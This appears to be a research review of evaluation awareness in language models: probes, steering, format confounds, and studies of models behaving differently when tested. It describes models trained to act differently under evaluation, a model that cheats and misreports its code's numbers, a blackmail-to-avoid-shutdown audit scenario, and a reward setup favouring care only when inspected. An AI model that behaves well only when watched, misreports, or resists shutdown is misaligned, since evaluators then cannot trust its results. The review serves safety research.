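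These studies best support entanglement as an explanation where the condition is correlated with the answer, because the prevalence argument then implies that any method that fully matches the distributions must lose some task performance. Entanglement explains less in cases like pathology, where fine-tuning made the centre far less prominent and most task scores rose. The original training probably just had no objective to remove the traces. When training does include such an objective and the information still survives, a likely cause is that the adversary was too weak to find it. A good score against the training adversary is therefore weak evidence of removal until a fresh, stronger attacker has also failed.

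## Reading test-versus-deployment from language models' activations

Benchmark questions and users' requests differ in wording, layout and subject as well as in purpose, so a probe that distinguishes tests from real use may be detecting any of these differences. A laboratory comparing two scanners can avoid this problem by scanning the same slice of tissue on both. Most of the disagreement about evaluation awareness in language models is over which differences the probes detect.

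### How the probes work

Most of these probes need no classifier training. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and records the activations at one layer. The probe is the direction from one average to the other,

v = (m_test − m_real) / |m_test − m_real|,

where m_test and m_real are the mean activation vectors. To score a new prompt, the experimenter takes the dot product of v with each token's activations and averages over the tokens. A higher score means that the prompt looks more like a test.

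Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried six contrasts at each of 80 layers and chose one that used 203 direct questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, each with a "yes" and a "no" option. They recorded the activations at the answer, once with each option filled in, and used the difference as the probe's direction. The text was almost identical in both cases, but the direction may reflect the word "yes" as well as the idea of a test.

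Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), each labelled as testing or deployment. The chosen probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature rather than a spurious correlation.

Those baselines were too weak to support that conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier using only word counts and separated the same 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choices" pointed to a test, and words like "write" and "me" pointed to a real user. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier was trained on labelled SAD prompts and the probe was not. But it shows that any direction sensitive to multiple-choice wording would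 do well on this dataset. Nguyen and colleagues also used SAD to choose the best layer, which would have raised the score somewhat.

They then applied the probe to four datasets for testing whether models deceive people. It classified every prompt in a set about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of those in a set about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% in a role-playing set, and 37% in a set of short scenarios where lying is advantageous. They took this as a warning that models already represent safety evaluations as artificial. But the probe also mistakenly flagged real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, so it may be responding to that resemblance, which would be less worrying.

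### Does the signal grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction and reported the distance. This distance grew with model size, which they described as a power law that could forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis because these did not follow the trend, citing earlier reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

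*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) adds Qwen back and tests 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table also shows how accurately each model classified the SAD prompts when asked directly, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Relative depth runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

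| Model | Best probe AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
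| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

The probe scores fell with model size in Gemma 2, went up and down in Qwen 2.5, and were highest in a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, so they do not follow a power law. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the SAD prompts. The models could not complete the prompts from memory and predicted them less accurately than comparable text, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain Qwen's results.

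Manek's main finding was that the best layer for the probe moved from late in the network in smaller models to early in larger ones. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, making it available sooner. The opposite seems more likely for the two largest Qwen models, because their best layer, at a relative depth of 0.02, is the first of 48. At that layer the model has barely begun to combine information from different words, so a probe can use little more than which words the prompt contains.

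The shift is also uncertain. Many layers score almost equally well, so when Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and at most across 83%.

Noël also found a reason why the two studies could reach different conclusions about size. The experimenter has to choose wordings for the test and deployment prompts, and the method doesn't determine which ones. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of real use, attached each to identical tasks, and paired them into 36 contrasts. The table shows three of these contrasts for four Qwen 2.5 models, all using the same description of a monitored trial as the test. The scores are distances from an AUROC of 0.5, as in Chaudhary and colleagues' analysis.

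| Description of real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A live service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 contrasts, 21 gave scores that rose with size and 15 gave scores that fell. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for each contrast was largely the same when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the SAD prompts. The published correlations from both studies lie within the range that Noël produced by changing only the wording.

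Reporting only the best of many layers also inflates the scores. Noël rebuilt Manek's probes for four Qwen models after randomly swapping the test and deployment labels within pairs. This makes the probes' directions meaningless, yet they still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. In Chaudhary and colleagues' data, a more limited correction for choosing the best layer lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.60 to 0.56, so their 15 models may well show a real upward trend for one particular wording. Noël estimates that comparing models in general would require averaging over at least nine wordings.

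### The format objection

The difference between the average activations on test prompts and on real ones includes everything that differs between the two sets. Suppose one activation is 1 for tests and 0 for real use, and another is 3 for prompts with lettered answer options and 0 for the rest. If every test prompt has options and no real one does, the averages are (1, 3) and (0, 0), so the probe's direction before scaling is (1, 3). The test prompts score 1 + 9 = 10 and the real ones score 0, so a sensible threshold is 5. The probe then misclassifies a real user's question with lettered options, which scores 9, and a test without options, which scores 1. The model in this example does encode whether it is being tested, but the probe's score depends mostly on the format.

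Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked for this problem by varying purpose and format separately. The four groups of prompts came from these sources:

- **Benchmark-format tests** came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard collections of exam-style questions.
- **Casual tests** were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.
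- **Casual real use** came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT.
- **Benchmark-format real use** consisted of the ShareGPT requests again, after the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned to separate benchmark-format tests from casual real use, with prompts of similar length. A "paired" probe learned from all four groups, so format did not predict purpose in its training data. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

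| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark-format real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe sorted the prompts almost entirely by format. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the users' requests in academic language without adding a benchmark's structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. Results were similar at other layers.

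This is a serious problem for any probe trained on benchmarks and chats. It applies less directly to Nguyen and colleagues' probe, whose two sets of prompts had the same format. That probe could still have picked up multiple-choice wording in some other way, and its scores on SAD can't rule this out because format and purpose are correlated in SAD too.

### What did the paired probe learn?

Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as evidence that probes can learn a prompt's purpose once format no longer reveals it. However, both groups of real-use prompts came from ShareGPT, and neither group of test prompts did. The rewritten requests keep the subjects that ShareGPT users asked about, so a probe could classify nearly all the prompts correctly by recognising their source.

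The casual tests make this explanation more likely. They count as tests only because they come from a benchmark's files. Each is the opening line of a dialogue, without the questions that make MuTual a test, and doesn't require the model to show what it can do. The paired probe still classified all of them as tests.

The probe's success is also less impressive because a linear probe could learn almost any way of dividing the four groups of prompts in half, provided the prompts within each group stay close enough to their average activation vector. Unless the four averages lie in a single plane, for any two of them, some direction gives those two a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0.

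A control modeled on Hewitt and Liang's random labels would test this. The experimenter would train a probe to separate benchmark-format tests and casual real use from the other two groups, a meaningless division. If this probe did as well as the paired one, the paired probe's accuracy would be little evidence that it had learned purpose. Another check would be to keep some sources out of training. Devbunova split the pooled prompts 80/20, so prompts from every source appeared in both training and testing. A probe that had learned purpose should also work on benchmarks left out of training and on user requests from WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

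### Do safety prompts look like tests?

Devbunova also ran both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe classified any of the requests as a test. This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, whose probe flagged most of their deception prompts as tests.

The two studies used different models, probes and datasets, so the results may not conflict. Most harmful requests in these collections are short instructions like those a user might type. The insider-trading and sandbagging prompts contain long scripted scenarios or multiple-choice questions with strict rules for the answer. If both probes respond largely to format, that would explain both results. Running both probes on both kinds of safety prompt in the same model would allow a direct comparison.

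In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that format affects the score from Nguyen and colleagues' probe. They applied the probe to the 371 role-playing prompts and asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite each prompt as a casual paragraph without labels or headings. From seven rewrites, they kept the one that the probe scored as most deployment-like. The share of prompts classified as deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% after random changes. The probe still classified most prompts as tests, so casual formatting accounts for only part of the score.

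The rewrites also changed how six models, including the probed model, responded. Deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to evaluation awareness, but some of the rewrites changed the task. One original prompt told the model to play an employee spreading rumours about a colleague, while in the rewrite a user asked for advice on spreading them. A model can refuse to give that advice, or argue against the plan, without detecting whether it is being tested.

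### What 37 open models can detect

Researchers can study evaluation awareness by using probes or by asking the model. For their benchmark in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. According to Devbunova, leading models reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. A newer benchmark of the same kind, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), uses 20 differently worded questions and scores a transcript by the share of answers that call it an evaluation, which makes the result less dependent on a single wording.

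Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of the two approaches in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, using 37 open models and variants with up to 32 billion parameters. On 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' benchmark, 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same transcripts.

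Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, affected AUROC more than model size did. Within a model family, it raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07. Letting a model reason before it answered made no reliable difference.

The probe results did not show the same benefit. Nayan and colleagues used Nguyen and colleagues' method on SAD prompts to probe eleven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen2 families before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, the best layer's AUROC was higher in four models and lower in seven, and the average change was about zero. This suggests that the information comes mainly from pretraining, where telling kinds of text apart helps a model predict what comes next. Instruction tuning may mostly improve the model's ability to answer a question about that information.

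Nayan and colleagues then tested the models on Devbunova's four groups of prompts, where a prompt's format no longer indicated its purpose. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, so their earlier success probably depended largely on format.

Even 0.622 may overstate what the models could do. It was the best of 32 results, and it came from Gemma3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models. Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, which is further below chance than the best score was above it. This spread suggests that the models were responding to cues unrelated to purpose, which happened to help some and mislead others. The dataset also partly explains the low scores, since no model could reasonably work out that an opening line from a dialogue belongs to a benchmark.

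### Probes that survive rewriting

In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues added text to the SAD prompts and asked models to classify them. They report that the added text disrupted the models' answers but did not affect the internal representation. They tested this most directly in Gemma2-9B-Instruct, using a logistic-regression probe trained only on the original prompts.

| Text added to every prompt | Accuracy of the model's answers | Probe AUROC |
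|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| A request for reasoning and an answer in a fixed format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| A statement that the AI is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| The same statement, plus a warning about retraining | 33.8% | 0.991 |

The probe could have kept its scores by recognizing words that distinguish tests from real requests. The same text was added to both, so those words were still there. Word counts alone can separate these prompts almost perfectly.

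The model's accuracy fell in the third row because the prompt there includes a statement that the model is in a test, which led it to answer "test" much more often. Compared with the original version, its accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points on test prompts and fell by 57 points on deployment prompts. Answering "test" was reasonable given the prompt, but the experimenters kept the original labels, so they counted that answer as wrong on deployment prompts.

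This experiment could have checked whether the probe reads an abstract notion of being tested. If it does, the statement about testing should have raised its score on every prompt. AUROC can't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change if they all rise by the same amount. The average scores before and after the change would be more informative. The choice of probe also matters, since a mean-difference probe stayed near chance in the same test.

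### Framing and refusals

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of the situation change how models respond to harmful requests. They gave 35 models 200 HarmBench requests, each in its original form and with four framings, and used a language model to judge the replies. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt described a real situation and to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the reply. Of the 140 comparisons between a model's results with and without a framing, 21 were statistically significant. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B but made almost no difference on average.

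The "real" and "graded" framings both made the models more cautious, by similar amounts. This doesn't fit the usual worry that models behave well only in tests. If they did, describing a situation as real should have made them comply more. Both framings may simply suggest that the reply has consequences.

A separate experiment compared 2,587 pairs of real and hypothetical prompts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Under the hypothetical framing, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. By this measure, most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, which rose from 72.1% to 77.6%. A hypothetical situation is not the same as a test, so this result is little evidence of whether the model recognised a test.

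### One ability or several?

Nayan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in six ways for most of their models, and only one of the 15 possible pairs of measures had a significant correlation. Models that were better at classifying transcripts were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (−0.79), and this held after accounting for model size. Success at classifying transcripts was almost unrelated to probe scores (−0.11) or to success on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18). They concluded that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely connected things.

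That may be right, but unreliable measurements also weaken correlations. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, a perfect underlying relationship appears as a correlation of about √(r₁r₂). Noël estimated the reliability of a probe based on a single wording at 0.012 to 0.263, depending on the model family. If the other measure had a reliability of 0.8, a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.46. The near-zero correlation with probe scores does show that one measure can't substitute for the other, but it is weak evidence that models' answers and their activations reflect different abilities.

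### Separating cues from the idea of a test

These studies support the claim that language models encode cues associated with tests, such as answer options, exam-like wording and explicit mentions of evaluation, and that linear probes can read them. It is much harder to show that a model has a general representation of being tested, one that responds the same way to any cue. Matching prompts more carefully only partly helps. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic, but the prompts still differed in words that indicated a test or real use.

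In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to add a special symbol to its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation. Probes built by contrasting test prompts with deployment prompts predicted the symbol at roughly chance level. The model mostly responded to exam-like cues, not to the apparent intent behind a request.

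A better experiment would make the model work out whether it is in a test from facts that reveal nothing separately. For example, every prompt could include a batch number and a rule for interpreting it:

| Rule in the prompt | Batch number | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Even batches are tests, odd batches are real users | 4172 | Test |
| Even batches are tests, odd batches are real users | 4173 | Real use |
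| Odd batches are tests, even batches are real users | 4172 | Real use |
| Odd batches are tests, even batches are real users | 4173 | Test |

This has the same structure as the inverting scanner. Each rule and each number appears equally often in tests and in real use, so any weighted sum of rule and number has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. To make source, format and subject useless as cues, the experimenter would attach all four combinations of rule and number to the same tasks, drawn from several benchmarks and several collections of user requests, and present each task in both casual and benchmark format.

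The probe should be trained on a separate set of prompts that openly describe tests and real use in many different ways. If it then separated the coded prompts well, it would be detecting something the model had worked out from the rule and the number, and that also arises when a prompt openly describes a test. A probe that relied on words or format would score about 0.5 on the coded prompts.

Training a new probe on the coded prompts would be less convincing, since it might detect only the result of combining a rule with a number. The experimenter could check for this by writing matching prompts in which the code determines something irrelevant, such as which of two offices stores the batch. A probe for tests should not respond to which office the code indicates.

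A failed probe would be harder to interpret than a successful one. The model might be unable to apply the rule, so the experimenter should first ask it about each situation in a separate run and keep only models that answer correctly. Even a capable model might not work out whether it is in a test unless the task depends on the answer. The experimenter could add a version in which the correct reply differs between tests and real use, and probe the activations just before the reply. If the probe succeeded only in that version, the model could represent the distinction but would not do so routinely.

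## Whether language models use what they encode about being tested

A language model that uses what it encodes about being tested could produce remarks that the situation looks like a test, or it could behave differently, such as by refusing a harmful request that it would otherwise have carried out. Such remarks are easier to search for than changes in behaviour, but the changes matter more for safety.

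### Probe scores and remarks about tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares probes, remarks and steering in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Its probes are based on pairs of prompts in which one prompt addresses the model as a real user would and the other as an AI evaluator would. At the best layer in each model, the probe separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in WildChat with an AUROC above 0.7. The two collections also differ in topic, style and length, so the format objection to earlier probes applies here too. In Nvidia's Nemotron, the last-token probe worked only in the earliest layers, before the model has done much processing of the prompt.

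To measure remarks about being tested, the researchers collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). At least 93.9% of every model's replies scored 0. The rank correlation between probe scores and ratings was below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, random directions reached a higher correlation than the probe.

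The low correlations are weaker evidence of a disconnect than they seem. All 1,000 prompts came from the same benchmark, so the comparison leaves out the difference between tests and real use that the probe was built to detect. The ratings also vary too little to allow a high correlation. Suppose a share p of the replies gets the same nonzero rating, and these are exactly the replies with the highest probe scores. The rank correlation is then only

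√(3p(1 − p)).

Only five of Nemotron's 3,000 replies had a nonzero rating, so even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of about 0.07. For Qwen3-32B, 5.3% of replies had a nonzero rating, which raises the maximum correlation to about 0.39. The probe reached 0.19 on Qwen3-32B and random directions reached 0.13, so a modest relationship is possible.

The researchers then steered four of the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations. Steering towards the test side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Since no reply can score above 3, at least about half of Qwen3-8B's replies must have shown some sign of awareness. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and it often returned empty replies. Steering the other way could hardly lower the ratings because they were already close to 0.

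So the direction can make a model talk about tests, but it may not do so in normal use. At full strength, the added vector was as long as an average activation vector, which may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The direction also came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may simply make the model more likely to mention evaluators. The ratings don't show whether the models' answers became more honest.

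### Models trained to behave differently in tests

To measure behaviour, researchers can train a model to do something harmless only in tests. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a Nemotron model to write Python type hints, which are optional labels for the kinds of data a program handles, when it was being evaluated but not when it was deployed. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua gave an intermediate version of this model coding questions with prompts that varied in how clearly they suggested a test, and switched its step-by-step reasoning on or off.

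Even without reasoning, the model generally used type hints more often when the prompts suggested a test, so it didn't need to write down that it was in a test before acting on the cue. The model sometimes reasoned when told not to, and Kroiz and colleagues discarded 17% of the replies that were supposed to contain no reasoning.

They also steered the model along a direction obtained by contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about deployment. Steering towards evaluation increased the use of type hints and steering towards deployment reduced it, with or without reasoning. The direction came from the model before its special training, so that training had apparently attached a new behaviour to a distinction the model already encoded.

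The model was less reliable when it had to infer that it was being tested from something it had learned. Hua and colleagues had also taught it that a fictional company, Wood Labs, always evaluates models. Kroiz and colleagues found that at this stage of training, the model often showed no sign of evaluation awareness when the system prompt involved Wood Labs, so an open mention of a test was evidently a much stronger cue.

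In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained similar models, resampled parts of their reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test, and checked whether the behaviour remained. The gap in type-hint use between tests and deployment was still 7.0% in Nemotron and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Anyone who monitored only what these models wrote about tests would have missed the difference.

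Montoya and colleagues trained probes on non-coding examples that contrasted tests with deployment, then applied them to coding replies in which the model didn't mention being tested. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen3.5. Because they transferred to a different subject, they are less likely to have learned only the layout of particular benchmarks.

Models may also use different directions to recognise a test and to decide what to do about it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a model trained to act on the cue. The researchers split the usual steering direction into a part for recognising the situation and a part for selecting an action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model behave more as it did in tests, without a proportional increase in remarks about being tested. Those remarks did reinforce the change in behaviour.

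Researchers trained the connection between tests and behaviour into all these models. These cases show that a model can use the cue without mentioning it and that steering can reveal this, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces the same connection.

### Steering production models

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, quotes the results of a related experiment from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model. During automated audits, Anthropic suppressed several directions associated with evaluation awareness. Suppressing one of them, which contrasted testing with conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced the model's remarks about tests. The other directions and random controls had much smaller effects.

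This is more direct evidence of use than a probe score, because steering changed the model's behaviour. It suggests that Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat better in audits because it recognised them as tests. The steered model still misbehaved less often than an unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more often than Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

The effect of suppressing a direction depends on what else the direction encodes. If test prompts also tend to describe dangerous situations, the difference between average activations on test and non-test prompts will include some of the model's caution about danger. Suppressing it could then increase misbehaviour even if recognising a test had no effect on behaviour. Suppressing random directions as a control doesn't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to encode much of that caution.

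On the open model Kimi-K2.5, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine ways of constructing a steering direction, including four taken from Claude system cards. Only one of those four, a contrast between fiction and reality, transferred to Kimi, and it changed harmfulness along with evaluation awareness. A new direction, built from prompts that nudged the model to consider whether it was in a test, could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength tested. If awareness alone controlled harmful behaviour, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects on harm.

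A model that recognises a test could look safer than it would be with real users, or more dangerous. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of steering in open reasoning models, notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

### Reading Claude's activations in plain language

Anthropic has also tried to detect evaluation awareness without choosing a direction in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model. The first writes a short description of a single activation vector, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the trained systems reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance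 in the activations.

Researchers tested Opus 4.6 for evaluation awareness by choosing 50 random tokens from its replies in each transcript and generating a description at each one. They counted a transcript as aware if another model found that at least one description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of employees using Claude for coding, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

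The 5% threshold is low for a method that checks descriptions of 50 tokens per transcript. If the method wrongly finds awareness in one description in 1,000, it will flag about 4.9% of transcripts by mistake. With 100 tokens per transcript, the same error rate would flag 9.5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions.

As expected, the descriptions mentioned tests more often when the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness, and less often when they steered it away. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For instance, an exam question about a chemical measurement became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. Awareness was the same or lower in all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

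The descriptions sometimes mention details that were never in the text, although their general themes are more reliable. Like a powerful probe, the model that writes them could also infer things that the activation doesn't encode. It is a copy of Claude, so it could detect signs of a chemistry exam in an activation and work out for itself that the question comes from a benchmark. The researchers think this is less likely than if they had asked Claude about the whole transcript, because the describing model receives only one vector at a time, but they didn't rule it out.

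The method can also miss awareness that is easy to see in the text. In a scenario that tests whether Claude will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than Claude's own remarks did. The 50 tokens described often didn't include the short passage where Claude mentioned the test, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't refer to it.

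### What a score of 6 means

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, goes further and tries to measure how often awareness affects the model's choices. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each automated audit, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. The scores have these meanings:

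- **1:** the investigator's readings show no sign that the model treats the situation as a test.
- **2 to 5:** the evidence is weak, or the awareness has no connection to anything the model does.
- **6 or higher:** the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Taken at face value, this means that recognising a test helped shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audits. That is a much stronger claim than that a probe could detect awareness in 43% of transcripts, because it means the model used that awareness.

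Each score still rests on an interpretation of the model's activations and text. To confirm that awareness caused a choice, the investigator would have to suppress the awareness and see whether the choice changed. The score also doesn't show whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse.

cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A simple example shows why the 43% can't supply one. Suppose the model never misbehaves in those transcripts and misbehaves in 3% of the others, so that the overall rate is 1.7%. If the transcripts are otherwise alike, removing the awareness would raise the overall rate to 3%. But if the model mostly recognises the scenarios that tempt it most, the rate without awareness could be far higher than 3%. And if the model would have made equally safe choices anyway, the rate wouldn't change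 at all.

Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude may notice and mention tests but should behave the same way whether or not it is in one. In the terms used for scanners and hospitals, this requires an invariant output but not an invariant representation. A score of 6 or higher would be a sign of failure only if the model would have chosen differently with a real user.

### One added line about testing

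*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such a difference directly in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment gave the model a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Took a shortcut, original prompt | Took a shortcut, line added | Change |
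|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

Both models could read the line, so a difference in their ability to detect a test is unlikely to explain the contrast between them. Fable 5.2 responded much more strongly to the same information. The result also suggests Fable 5.2 wasn't treating every run of the original task as a test, or at least not as a test of its behaviour. If it had been, telling it so should have made little difference.

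The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and because the runs were expensive, it covered only the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests. A sentence announcing a benchmark is also unusual in a prompt. The author originally described the model as very paranoid in the post's title, but changed the title after a reader's comment and is no longer sure the description is right.

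In a benchmark of such temptations that peralice helped to build, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, about 30%. When Fable 5.2 did cheat, it sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made the graders' correct verdicts look like errors. It also exploited an unintended weakness in an ordinary programming benchmark. Its good behaviour may therefore be specific to situations that look like tests of honesty.

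### Knowing what a test is for

The added line gave the model two pieces of information, that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated these in a study at OpenAI. They looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised the rate substantially if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it substantially if the purpose was wrong.

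Hsu and Arnesen also compared these evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied had lower success rates in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved well only when tested. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the test was about. For example, a model that finds a locked folder and assumes the test measures persistence might try to get around the lock, when the test measures whether it respects restrictions. In real use, with no test to interpret, the same model might stop and ask.

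This suggests that an agent's behaviour may depend less on whether it is being tested or used for real than on its estimate of what the grader wants. That could also help explain why telling 35 open models that a grader would assess their replies, without telling them what the grader was looking for, had only a modest effect on how often they complied with harmful requests.

OpenAI has nevertheless described models' ability to recognise tests as a growing problem. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a 3 December news report, the company said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. The summary gives no figures for how often this happens or how large the effect is, but it notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic replies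 from simulated tools can reveal a test.

One response is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists evaluation awareness as one of three reasons ordinary tests may not predict how a model will behave after release. Its method takes real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the beginning of each, and simulates how a new model would continue. The model then has far fewer cues that it is being tested, though the method works best for situations that users have already been in.

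### When training makes the cue pay

Pretraining gives a model reasons to distinguish kinds of text, but not obviously a reason to behave better in a test. Reinforcement learning can provide that reason. Suppose an agent can do a task carefully or take a shortcut. In half of its training episodes, the grader inspects how the agent worked, and careful work earns 1 point more than a shortcut. In the other half, the grader checks only the result, and careful work earns 0.5 points less because the agent sometimes runs out of time. The table gives the average reward compared with always taking the shortcut.

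| Policy | Inspected episodes | Other episodes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always work carefully | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Work carefully only if inspected | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

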